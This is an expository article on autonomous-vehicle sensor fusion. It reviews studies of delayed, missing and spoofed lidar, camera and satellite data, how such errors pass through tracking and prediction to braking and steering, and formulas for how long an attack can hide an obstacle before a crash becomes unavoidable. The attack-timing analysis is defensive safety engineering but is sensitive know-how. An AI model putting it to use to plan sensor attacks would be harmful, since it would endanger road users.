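Waymo has compared combinations of sensors while training its models. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The article gives no figures and doesn't specify whether Waymo retrained the models for the remaining sensors or only cut off an input. These two tests can give very different results.

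The effect of losing a sensor also depends on whether the remaining sensors can measure the same things. A stored map supplies some of the missing information, and Waymo treats its maps as an extra input that helps in poor visibility. But a car without cameras can use the map only to locate a traffic light, not to determine whether it is red.

### When the data arrive late

Late data are harder to notice than missing data because each image or point cloud is genuine. In 2025, two research groups measured the effect of late data by pairing up-to-date data from one sensor with older data from another. Both assumed an attacker who had already broken into the car's internal network. Overloaded computers and networks can also delay data by accident, though usually by less.

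Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), tested the detection network MVXNet on KITTI, a public set of drives recorded around Karlsruhe, and a second network, BEVFusion, on nuScenes, a public set recorded in Boston and Singapore. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more of the real objects and adds fewer false ones.

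| Network and objects | All data on time | Camera one frame late | Lidar one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 73.2 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 25.6 |
| BEVFusion, average of ten classes | 68.4 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 24.8 |

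The lidar matters most in both networks. MVXNet hardly seems to use its camera, since its score for cars was still 84.0 when the images were five frames old. Although it combines both sensors, the images would probably do little to counter an attacker who controlled the lidar. BEVFusion makes more use of its cameras, and up-to-date images limited the damage from late lidar data. When both inputs were late, they were consistent with each other but showed a scene that had already passed.

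BEVFusion's scores hardly change as the delay grows from one frame to five, although the data should be getting steadily more out of date. The figures for longer delays therefore deserve some caution.

Tracking gave the opposite result. Shahriar and colleagues tested a network that detects cars and follows them from frame to frame, using a score that starts at a perfect 100 and subtracts for missed cars, false detections and mistaken identities. The network scored 82.1 with all data on time, 81.3 with the lidar three frames late, and 22.1 with the camera three frames late. The researchers suggest that the texture and colour in images make it easier to recognise the same car again. The sensor that matters most therefore depends on the task, and a car that could detect obstacles without its camera may still need it to track them.

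Finkenzeller and colleagues compared four detection networks, each with a different fusion design, on four short KITTI scenes. The table shows recall, the share of real objects that a network found, averaged over the four scenes.

| Network | Fusion design | All data on time | Camera 0.2 s late | Lidar 0.2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Early | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| EPNet | Middle | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
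| CLOCs | Late | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Frustum ConvNet | In sequence | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The researchers conclude that late lidar data do more harm on average than late camera data, but EPNet accounts for nearly all of the difference. The performance of CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet collapsed whichever sensor was late. Both rely on matching what the two sensors detect, which a delay in either sensor's data can prevent.

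The second conclusion is that early fusion is more robust, because the network can draw on all the raw data. With lidar data 1.6 seconds old, the early-fusion network VirConv-L still found 85% of the cars during a left turn at about 30 km/h, although the car travels some 13 metres in that time. The network may have taken its distances from the images, but the scoring method may also have inflated the result. Finkenzeller and colleagues noticed that scores sometimes rose with longer delays because a different car had by then reached the same spot, and the scoring does not check whether it is the same car.

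A single network is weak evidence for a rule about early fusion, and MVXNet is evidence against one. Shahriar and colleagues also class MVXNet as early fusion, yet it lost almost nine tenths of its score for cars when the lidar was one frame late. The two studies use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the contrast is too large to ignore. How early a network combines its sensor data probably matters less than whether it can get the same information from another sensor.

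Longer delays can cause the car to miss a nearby object. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed a vehicle just 10 metres ahead. If that vehicle were stationary, a car travelling faster than about 45 km/h could not stop in time, even on a dry road. The demonstration used only one network, which is known to be sensitive to late lidar data, and did not measure how often it fails. Attacks can cause much longer delays. Zhang and colleagues cite some that slowed processing by more than 8 seconds, whereas earlier studies of misaligned sensors typically assumed less than half a second.

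### Why a detection score is not a safety measure

Part of the fall from 84.1 to 9.7 comes from how detections are scored. Finkenzeller and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the volume shared by the network's box and the true box is more than half of their combined volume. For a 4.5-metre car, a box with the right size and direction fails once it is 1.5 metres too far forward or back. At 30 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 0.2 seconds. Lidar data that arrives 0.2 seconds late could therefore make every parked car along the road count as missed, even if the network detected them all and only misplaced them by that distance.

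The danger of that error depends on where the parked cars are. If they are well clear of the self-driving car's path, it may not matter. In a narrow street, or when the car is stopping behind one of them, an error of 1.7 metres could cause a collision. The score counts the error the same in all these cases, and it gives a van on the far side of the road the same weight as one in the car's own lane.

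A good score can also mislead, because a tracker can score well on out-of-date data. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed camera and lidar by the same five frames, the tracking score fell only from 82.1 to 80.9. At KITTI's ten frames a second, the tracker's data was half a second old, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time.

A closed-loop test measures safety more directly because the car acts on what it perceives. Shahriar and colleagues ran the Autoware driving system in a simulated district of Tokyo and fed it old lidar data labelled as new. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already gone past. The old data also disturbed the car's estimate of its own position, and the car drove into a kerb. These runs show that late data can cause a crash,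 but not how often, and the team has not repeated the attack on a real vehicle. The simulated car used its only camera for traffic lights, so the test gives little evidence of whether a full set of cameras would have detected the truck.

### Does fusion defeat attacks on a single sensor?

There is a sound argument that fusing data from several sensors protects a car when one of them is attacked. An attacker who erases a pedestrian from the lidar data leaves the camera data unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues note that a camera detection can cancel the attack. They also cite benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust against attacks on one sensor. The same reasoning applies to false satellite signals when the car has other ways to estimate its position.

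How much protection this gives depends on how the car handles disagreement between its sensors. Suppose the camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and report a phantom in one empty scene in 1,000, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed, no attack | Phantoms, no attack | Lidar removal attack | Lidar injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 | Camera still finds 99 in 100 | Phantom gets through |
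| Report an object only if both detect it | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Pedestrian always missed | Camera blocks nearly every phantom |

With two sensors, no fixed rule of this kind stops both attacks. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which stops both for objects that all three can detect. But a majority vote would discard a pedestrian whom only the lidar detects in a dust storm. A practical system has to trust different sensors in different conditions, and an attacker can try to create the conditions in which the system trusts the compromised sensor.

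Some attacks can mislead a car even when it combines data from several sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe one that falsifies only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that the lidar determines the fused result. Another spoofs satellite positioning when the satellite signal can override more reliable sensors. It pushed a position estimate based on satellite, inertial and lidar data far enough to take the car off the road. A third uses a physical object whose shape makes both camera and lidar software miss it, so the two sensors agree on a wrong result.

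Voting also requires at least two sensors that measure the same thing. Lidar and radar don't measure the color of a traffic light, so they can't reveal an attack that makes a red light look green. The car would have to detect the mistake from indirect evidence, such as crossing traffic.

Published studies can't establish how often sensor fusion works against attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. Most of the demonstrated successes therefore apply to a car that relies on one sensor, unlike a modern robotaxi. But the count doesn't show that fusion would have stopped the other 55, because researchers hadn't tested them against it. The survey also doesn't cover the learned fusion used in current driverless cars.

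### Spare sensors and different sensors

A second camera with an overlapping view protects against a cracked lens or a leaf on the first. It delivers the same kind of data, so the rest of the software can work as before. But low sun can dazzle both cameras, and a flaw in their shared software affects both.

A spare sensor loses most of its benefit if even a small share of failures disable both sensors at once. In the earlier example, two sensors with independent failures were out together for only one hour in 100 million. If a tenth of each sensor's lost hours come from something that disables both, such as fog, they are out together for about one hour in 100,000, which is a thousand times more often.

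Sensors of different types have fewer weaknesses in common, but some causes still reach every type.

| Problem | Does another sensor of the same type help? | Does a different type help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked or covered camera lens | Yes, where the views overlap | Yes for obstacles, no for traffic lights |
| Low sun ahead | Little, if it faces the same way | Yes for obstacles |
| Dense fog | Little | Radar helps most |
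| Error in software shared by all the cameras | No | Yes for obstacles |
| Laser attack on one lidar | Only if another lidar covers that direction and escapes the attack | Yes, unless the lidar decides the fused result |
| Fault in the shared clock, power supply or data network | No | No |

The Autoware simulation illustrates the last row. The car had three lidars, but the attack used their shared internal network to send old data that appeared to come from all three, so the two extra lidars did not protect the car.

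Duplicate sensors can be made less alike. Zhang and colleagues mention drone controllers with several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one is less likely to disturb the others. A carmaker could similarly combine lidars from two manufacturers, but it would have to support both.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla and Waymo have drawn opposite conclusions from these trade-offs. According to Tesla's support page, the company removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y first, then from the Model S and Model X in 2022. One of the company's reasons is that roads are built for people, who drive by sight. As Electrek (2022) summarised the idea, Tesla therefore wants to reproduce human driving with cameras and neural networks, without radar data to "pollute" the system.

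The other reason is that Musk objects to having sensors that can conflict. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post that Teslarati reported. He maintains that Tesla's cars became safer once the company concentrated on cameras. He has also objected to the price, calling lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" in 2019, according to Fortune (2025).

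The effect of removing radar on safety is disputed. Thubron reported in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that Tesla claimed the Model 3 and Model Y had maintained or improved their active-safety results without radar. The Washington Post interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, who described more crashes and near misses after Tesla began disabling radar in cars already on the road, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Both accounts may be true, because active-safety tests put a car through a few fixed situations, while the interviews concern everyday driving. But interviews can't establish a crash rate, and these cars had just lost a sensor that their software had been using, which is the hardest case for any camera system.

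CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) reports that Dolgov set out Waymo's position in a talk in August 2026. He accepted that human drivers prove eyes are enough to drive at a human level, and he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product. But for driverless cars meant to be far safer than human drivers, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much work as the one before, so a design that improves quickly at first can stall well short of what a driverless car needs.

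Dolgov illustrated this with recordings in which the cameras show almost nothing. In a Phoenix dust storm, the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside, and on an unlit street it detected children chasing dogs. He says the three types of sensor are "not backups to each other", because the combined view is better than any one of them even when all are working. Elsewhere, however, Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Both descriptions fit, because the sensors overlap in finding obstacles and complement one another in nearly everything else.

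The table of fusion rules shows how hard it is to answer Musk's question about which sensor to trust when they disagree. Leaving out lidar and radar avoids that question and makes the car immune to attacks on them, but it doesn't correct camera errors and it removes a way to detect them. The argument from human eyesight doesn't solve this problem. It shows that cameras could match a human driver, given good enough software, which Dolgov accepts, but not how the car would detect a camera error.

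Dolgov's recordings don't prove his case either. They show that lidar detects people whom a camera misses, but a camera-only car could stay safe in a dust storm by slowing down or stopping. Its weaker sensing would then interrupt trips rather than cause injuries. The dark street is a harder example, because the car would have to account for the possibility that someone might be there undetected.

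Crash records don't show which set of sensors is safer. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 driverless miles by August 2026, far too few to measure how often its cars cause serious injury. The companies also differ in their maps, software and choice of roads, so even equal mileage would not isolate the effect of the sensors. Thirumalai himself told Fortune in 2025 that nobody could compare Waymo statistically with another system, because comparable safety figures did not exist. A fairer test would be to train one company's software separately for each set of sensors, run every version through the same closed-loop scenarios and publish the collision rates.

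## How a sensing error reaches the brakes and steering

A wrong measurement must pass through every stage of the software before it changes how the car moves, and each stage can weaken or worsen the error. For example, the sensors in a car travelling at 20 metres per second might detect a van that isn't there, or stop detecting a real lorry.

### Detection

A detector gives every possible object a confidence score and reports those that score above a threshold. Stray points and odd patches of pixels usually score too low to be reported. But an attack can also hide the lorry by pushing its score below the threshold, without erasing it completely. Learned detectors can also magnify small errors. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks in which a few false lidar points were enough to produce a whole object. Fusion with other sensors may then cancel the error or pass it on.

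### Tracking at ten frames per second

A tracker matches each frame's detections to the objects it is already following. A detection that matches none of them starts a tentative track, which counts as a real object only after more detections confirm it. If a confirmed object goes undetected, the tracker keeps it for a while and estimates where it has moved.

Suppose the software processes 10 frames per second, confirms a track after 3 detections in 5 frames and drops it after 5 misses in a row. These settings are illustrative and don't come from a real car. *Introduction to Track Logic*, a guide from the engineering software company MathWorks, gives a similar example that uses the same confirmation rule but allows 6 misses.

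| Error | How long it lasts | What the tracker does | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom van | 1 frame | Starts a tentative track and drops it 3 frames later | Nothing |
| Phantom van | 3 frames in a row | Confirms the van at the third frame | A van for 0.5 s |
| Hidden lorry | 1 to 4 frames in a row | Keeps the lorry at its estimated position | The lorry, slightly less accurately placed |
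| Hidden lorry | 5 frames in a row | Drops the lorry, then needs 3 detections to confirm it again | No lorry for 0.3 s |
| Hidden lorry | 10 frames in a row | The same | No lorry for 0.8 s |

One bad frame usually has no effect. After a single false detection and three misses, the phantom van can no longer reach 3 detections in 5 frames, and MathWorks' *checkDeletion* describes a rule that drops a tentative track at that point. Random noise rarely reaches that threshold either. If false detections appeared at the same spot in 1% of frames, independently, the chance of 3 or more in any given 5 frames would be about 1 in 100,000.

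However, three false frames in a row are enough to make the tracker report a van that isn't there. The tracker keeps the van until the fifth miss, so 0.3 seconds of false data cause it to report the van to the planner for half a second.

The car keeps tracking the lorry through four missed frames and drops it at the fifth. The car travels 6 metres in the 0.3 seconds that the lorry is missing, and correspondingly further in a longer attack. The attack has to be reliable, because a single detection resets the count of missed frames. If it hides the lorry in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time, compared with 3% if it hides the lorry in half of them. This suggests why Zhang and colleagues require 90% per frame before they call an error continuous, but the calculation is only a rough guide because real misses tend to cluster.

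### How other settings change the example

Running the same rules at 20 frames per second would halve all the times. Other trackers keep a lost object for longer. A 2024 version of *autoware multi object tracker*, the Autoware Foundation's documentation for its tracking software, gives a default track lifetime of 1 second, twice as long as in the example. *ByteTrack*, Roboflow's documentation for a video tracker, gives a default of 30 frames for keeping a lost track, or 3 seconds at 10 frames per second.

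A tracker can also use gradual decay instead of a fixed cut-off. According to a change log reproduced by CodeScene, Autoware's developers adjusted their tracker in August 2025 so that the estimated probability that an object exists decays with a half-life of 0.5 seconds. Without new detections, the estimate would fall to a quarter of its initial value after one second.

Remembering objects for longer after they disappear from the data protects against removal attacks, but it also keeps phantom objects around for longer, and the remembered positions become less accurate. If a car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared just as it disappears, a tracker that assumes steady speed will place it 4 metres too far forward after one second. Stricter confirmation also delays the response to real objects, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, because they have to pass the same test as phantoms.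 Waiting for a third detection already takes 0.2 seconds after the first.

MathWorks' *multiObjectTracker System object* explains that the tracker can immediately confirm a detection with a known class, such as "car", so one false frame might be enough to create a confirmed track. A more recent version of the Autoware Foundation documentation describes a setting that controls whether each input may start new tracks. A phantom in an input without that permission would never get its own track.

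### Prediction, planning and control

Once the phantom van has a track, the car's software predicts where it will go. Suppose the van's false position in the next lane shifts 0.3 metres sideways over 0.3 seconds. That looks like a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, so a simple forecast would move the van 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane, within 3 seconds. A shift too small to matter by itself can therefore lead the software to predict that the van will cut in. Smoothing the track before making the forecast reduces this effect. The software makes no forecast for the hidden lorry once its track is gone.

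Planning filters out sensing errors that don't affect the car's path. The car drives the same way if it detects a phantom van parked well off the road, or misses a real lorry that it would have passed at a safe distance anyway. But a phantom van in the car's own lane can trigger hard braking, and if the car misses a real lorry there, the planner has no obstacle to slow down for.

Control is the last stage and has little information for correcting a bad plan. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models a controller that repeatedly chooses the control inputs that minimise a cost function. One term favours reaching the point where the car's path crosses another vehicle's as quickly as possible, and another penalises large control inputs to keep the ride comfortable. The comfort term can soften the response to a brief error. But this controller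 gets other vehicles' positions only from perception, so its calculation leaves out any vehicle that perception misses.

### The error-propagation graph

Zhang and colleagues map these routes in what they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the software and physical outcomes, such as a collision or leaving the road. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow can carry conditions that must hold for the error to pass. Many of the conditions depend on four graded properties:

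- Precision is how closely the error matches the one the attacker intended.
- Continuity is how consistently the error recurs from frame to frame.
- Intensity is how far the error exceeds ordinary faults.
- Distance is how far from the car the error appears, and therefore how soon it calls for a response.

The graph also records whether the car is moving and whether the error changes over time. An error needs medium continuity to disturb tracking and high continuity to disturb prediction. Tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high, so an error that starts at medium can still disturb prediction. An error can cause braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving car.

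A phantom object created by a lidar attack can trigger braking in two ways. It can do so directly by appearing close to the car, though according to the survey, producing a phantom within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. Alternatively, a moving phantom can appear at medium distance, and the car's tracking and prediction software can forecast that it will cross the car's path. The planner may then brake hard even though no phantom is nearby.

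Two specialists drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 outside experts to check graphs of attacks they knew well. On each of six aspects, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graph contains no probabilities or times, so it can show that an error has a route to the brakes, but not how often or how quickly the error gets there.

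### What limits an attack

Sustained errors matter because driving software is built to correct brief ones. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a forecast based on earlier ones, so one bad value has limited influence. Errors in prediction are even harder to sustain. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was much harder than making it wrong for one.

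Sensing errors are more dangerous when an object is close, but they are also harder for an attacker to cause because the object fills more pixels and returns more lidar points. One attack that used physical objects made a lidar miss an obstacle as near as 5 metres on some equipment, but it worked less well as the obstacle got closer.

Better detection at close range helps more at low speed. A car moving at walking pace can still stop if an obstacle reappears 5 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the car in the earlier road test had to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away, so the improvement would have come too late.

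Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car, which can make attacks look more effective than they would be on a complete driving system. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has extra safeguards. It smooths trajectories before prediction and may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving. It also uses the neural predictor that researchers have attacked only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it bases its forecast largely on the lanes.

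One physical attack relied on small errors in the position of a parked car, which led the predictor to forecast that the car would move. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not have made a forecast for that car, so there is good reason to doubt that the attack would work on Apollo. Apollo may still be vulnerable to errors that affect vehicles already moving.

The outcome also depends on the scene. A misread stop sign is dangerous when another car is crossing but may go unnoticed on an empty road. Larger experiments support this. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. In just over half the runs, they altered the information passed from perception to control.

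Failing to detect a vehicle raised the odds of a collision about fivefold, and detecting one that wasn't there raised them about twofold. Errors about the first or second crossing car made collisions more likely, but errors about the third made them less likely. Errors that lasted the whole run did more harm than intermittent ones. A delay of 0.58 seconds increased the danger, but a delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions.

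These results come from one junction and a deliberately simple controller. Nascimento and colleagues also introduced the errors after perception, so no tracker could remove the brief ones. Intermittent errors might therefore do less harm in a complete system.

### Half a second of the wrong label

A classification error can disrupt tracking even when every detection is in the right place. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a recorded nuScenes scene by making a nearby car's label alternate between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker handled the two classes separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After 0.5 seconds of misclassification, it discarded the original track, along with the car's movement history.

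The new track contained less than half a second of motion, too little for the prediction software to forecast from. The system still detected the real car but no longer had a predicted path for it. A planner might avoid the car by treating it as stationary, which would be reasonable for a stopped car ahead but dangerous for one approaching from a side road.

Apollo and Autoware both use an object's type when tracking it, so the weakness is not limited to the tracker tested. According to its newer documentation, Autoware lets developers specify whether to trust an input's classification, which might reduce the problem. The demonstration used one recorded scene, and the researchers inserted the wrong labels into the data. It shows that half a second can be enough to break a track, but not that a car would then crash.

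### Errors in the car's own position

Localisation errors need separate treatment because several stages use the car's estimated position at once. To place a detected object on its map, the software adds the object's measured distance and direction to the car's estimated position. If that estimate is wrong by 0.8 metres to one side, the software places every object 0.8 metres too far to that side relative to the lanes. The objects' distances from the car are still correct, but a vehicle in the next lane may appear to be partly in the car's lane.

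A constant error in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position shifts objects on the map without changing their apparent speed, but a growing error makes stationary objects seem to move. If the estimate drifts by 0.5 metres in half a second, every parked car appears to be travelling at 1 metre per second, and the prediction software may project that false motion forward. A tracker can allow for uncertainty in the self-driving car's position, but this option was off by default in the 2024 Autoware documentation.

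Detection can suffer as well, because a wrong estimate of the car's motion distorts the lidar's point cloud, as described earlier.

A localisation error reaches the steering in fewer steps than a phantom van reaches the brakes, because no object has to be confirmed first. Suppose the software places the car half a metre to the left of its true position. The controller steers right until the estimate is back in the middle of the lane. The real car is then half a metre too far to the right, which is more than enough to touch the lane line on a local road, but the display would show it centred.

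Sensor fusion is the main protection. A filter can reject a satellite position that suddenly jumps away from the inertial and lidar estimates. A small error that grows gradually is harder to reject, because each new value is close to the last. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on satellite positioning are often accurate only to within metres. Such attacks can still cause harm, because driving requires errors well below a metre.

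The researchers also tested how a small position error affects prediction by shifting the car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded data, before detection and tracking. In the case they show, the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. They chose this shift to illustrate the problem, so the result is little evidence of how often an ordinary error of that size would have the same effect.

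### Which driving functions depend on which sensors

The table applies when no other sensor makes up for the missing data or overrides the false data. The false-data column draws mainly on the attack paths in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, while the missing-data column follows from what each sensor measures.

| Function | Sensor data missing | Sensor data false |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Without radar, lidar or camera detections of the obstacle, the car does not brake | A phantom causes needless hard braking, and a false distance can make braking too late |
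| Car following | If radar, lidar or cameras lose the vehicle ahead, the car may speed up towards it | A false distance or speed makes the car brake needlessly or close the gap |
| Lane keeping | Without cameras, the car loses the painted lines; without lidar, it may lose its precise position on the map | False lane lines, or a wrong position from lidar or satellites, steer the car out of its lane |
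| Intersections | Without cameras, the car cannot read traffic lights; without lidar or radar, it may miss crossing traffic in the dark | A misread light or sign can cause a traffic violation, and a missed or late vehicle can make an unsafe gap look safe |
| Route following | Without satellite positioning, the car can continue while it can match lidar or camera data to its map | A false satellite position can lead to a wrong turn |

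The same loss can therefore disable one function and barely affect another. For example, a car without satellite positioning may still brake for a pedestrian.

### When one network does most of the driving

The graph applies to modular systems and explicitly excludes end-to-end driving, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands without separate stages. Such a network may have no list of tracks, so the rule of 3 detections in 5 frames does not directly apply. Simulation evidence so far indicates that sensing errors still reach the brakes and steering in these systems.

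In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on 36 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. They corrupted the camera data, the lidar data or both, and scored each network from 0 to 100 for distance completed, with deductions for collisions and other violations.

| Network | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
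|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights for camera and lidar | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, with learned weights | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| New network that estimates the reliability of each region | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A camera-only network scored 18.4 with corrupted images. Adding a healthy lidar with a fixed equal weight did not help, because the bad images still influenced the path. TransFuser did better, but its weights depend on what the data appear to contain, not on whether the sensor is working. The new network gives less weight to damaged regions before planning, which partly substitutes for the checks between modules.

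The type of accident also depended on the fault. Faults that affected the whole input, such as low light or motion blur, tended to make TransFuser drive off the road. In one run, it classified a gravel verge as drivable and left the road at a bend. Local faults, such as dirt on part of the lens or a blocked sector of the lidar, tended to cause collisions. Tao and colleagues corrupted the input for the whole route, so their test doesn't show how long a network can tolerate a fault.

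An end-to-end network can also amplify its own errors. *AutoE2E* (2026) reports a first closed-loop test in which a network drove a car through five simulated scenes. The car hit nothing, but it left the road in four of the scenes, between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after the network took control. The developers traced this to one of the network's inputs, the recent history of the car's rate of turn. The network had learned to continue whatever turn the car was making, so a slight turn led to more turning.

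When the developers set that history to zero in a replay, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even where the live car had drifted 5 to 10 degrees. No sensor failed in this test, but a car normally gets its rate of turn from an inertial sensor, so a false reading could enter the same loop and keep affecting the steering after the sensor recovered.

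## Calculating how long an attack can run before the car is unsafe

In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the car could tolerate a removal attack lasting 1.25 seconds. This time varies with the speed, road and distance, but the method is the same: subtracting the car's stopping distance from the distance available and converting the remainder into time. A similar calculation works for a car drifting out of its lane. When the car's own position is also uncertain, the calculation has to follow many possible paths.

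### A hidden obstacle

Suppose an attack hides a stationary obstacle from the moment the car would first have seen it, and the car keeps its speed. The longest the obstacle can stay hidden is

T = (D − v × r − v² / 2a) / v

where D is the distance at which the car would first have seen the obstacle, v is the car's speed, r is the delay between the obstacle's reappearance and full braking, and a is the deceleration. The car covers v × r during the delay and v² / 2a while braking.

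With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a little gentler than in the lorry example, a car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres during the delay and 23 while braking. If it would normally first see the obstacle at 80 metres, it has about 49 metres to spare, so an attack that hides the obstacle can last 2.9 seconds before the car can no longer stop in time. At 110 km/h, the car needs 93 metres to stop, and a view of 150 metres leaves 1.9 seconds. With a view of 80 metres, it is 13 metres short and would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h even with every sensor working.

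| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Longest hidden time, seen at 80 m | Longest hidden time, seen at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 4.1 s | 9.1 s |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 2.9 s | 7.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 1.2 s | 4.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | under 0.1 s | 2.6 s |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | none | 1.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | none | 0.6 s |

Slowing down helps in two ways, as the formula shows when written as T = D/v − r − v/2a. A slower car takes longer to reach the obstacle, and it needs less of that time for braking. With a view of 80 metres, slowing from 100 to 80 km/h raises the tolerable time from almost zero to 1.2 seconds. A designer can also use the formula to find the maximum speed for a given attack duration. For example, the car has to stay below 70 km/h to tolerate two seconds of blindness with the same view.

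Each extra tenth of a second of delay cuts the attack time the car can tolerate by a tenth of a second. The delay must include the time the tracker needs to confirm the obstacle again (0.2 seconds in the earlier example), planning time and the time brake pressure takes to build. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, the tolerable attack time falls from 2.9 to 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h and from 1.9 seconds to zero at 110 km/h.

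Exceeding the limit even slightly can cause a collision at considerable speed, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If an obstacle stays hidden from a car travelling at 60 km/h for a tenth of a second too long, the car hits it at 16 km/h. If it stays hidden for half a second too long, the impact speed is 36 km/h.

The formula can also overstate how long the car stays safe, because it assumes that the attack starts at distance D. A car that normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would start slowing from 60 km/h about 55 metres from the obstacle. An attack that starts at that point makes a collision unavoidable after only 1.4 seconds, about half the time the formula gives. A tracker that keeps the obstacle in memory for a while recovers some of that time. But a worst-case claim has to use the shorter figure unless the car starts braking as soon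 as it detects the obstacle.

### Drifting out of the lane

A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side. If an attack makes the sideways error in the car's estimated position grow at 0.3 metres per second, and the controller follows the false position completely, the car reaches the lane line after about 2.8 seconds.

The alarm has to come before all of that time has passed, because the car needs some of it to recover. Suppose the car starts to steer back half a second after the alarm, and can then change its sideways speed by 1 metre per second every second. It drifts another 15 centimetres during the delay and almost 5 more before it stops moving outwards. The alarm therefore has to come within about 2.2 seconds of the start of the attack. A detection delay of 1.5 seconds leaves 0.7 seconds to spare, while a delay of 2.5 seconds is too long,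 even though the car is still inside its lane when the alarm sounds.

The error's growth rate and the margin both vary a lot in practice. If the error grows at only 0.1 metres per second, the alarm can take nearly 8 seconds. At 1 metre per second there is no time for an alarm, because the delay and the steering correction together use up a whole metre. Fast errors are easier to notice, though, so slow ones that never trigger an alarm can be the greater worry. The margin depends on the road. Nagata and colleagues put it at 0.29 metres on a local road, where the alarm would have to come within about 0.3 seconds.

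This calculation doesn't include the car's forward speed. At 110 km/h, a sideways drift of 0.3 metres per second requires a heading error of only about half a degree, so the car can easily follow the false position at any normal speed. Slowing down therefore gains much less time than it does with a hidden obstacle. Even an emergency stop from 60 km/h takes 3.3 seconds including the delay, which is longer than the car takes to reach the line. A car that brakes while still steering by the false position may stop across the line.

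### All the states the car could be in

Both calculations follow a single path from known values. During an attack, however, the car's true position and speed are uncertain, as are the movements of other road users. Reachability analysis accounts for this uncertainty by computing the set of all states the system could be in at each moment. The system is safe for as long as that set contains no unsafe state. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that this method covers every possible behavior, which no finite number of simulations can do.

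*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) gives a simple version of this calculation for a team of sensing agents following a moving target. When a detector flags false data, the method takes the target's estimated position from the last moment when the measured and expected distances agreed well enough. It draws a circle around that position and expands the radius at the target's maximum speed. If a car applies this method to a pedestrian last seen 2 metres from the lane, give or take half a metre, who can walk at up to 2 metres per second, the circle reaches the lane after 0.75 seconds. From then on, the car can't be sure that the pedestrian is outside the lane, even if the pedestrian hasn't moved.

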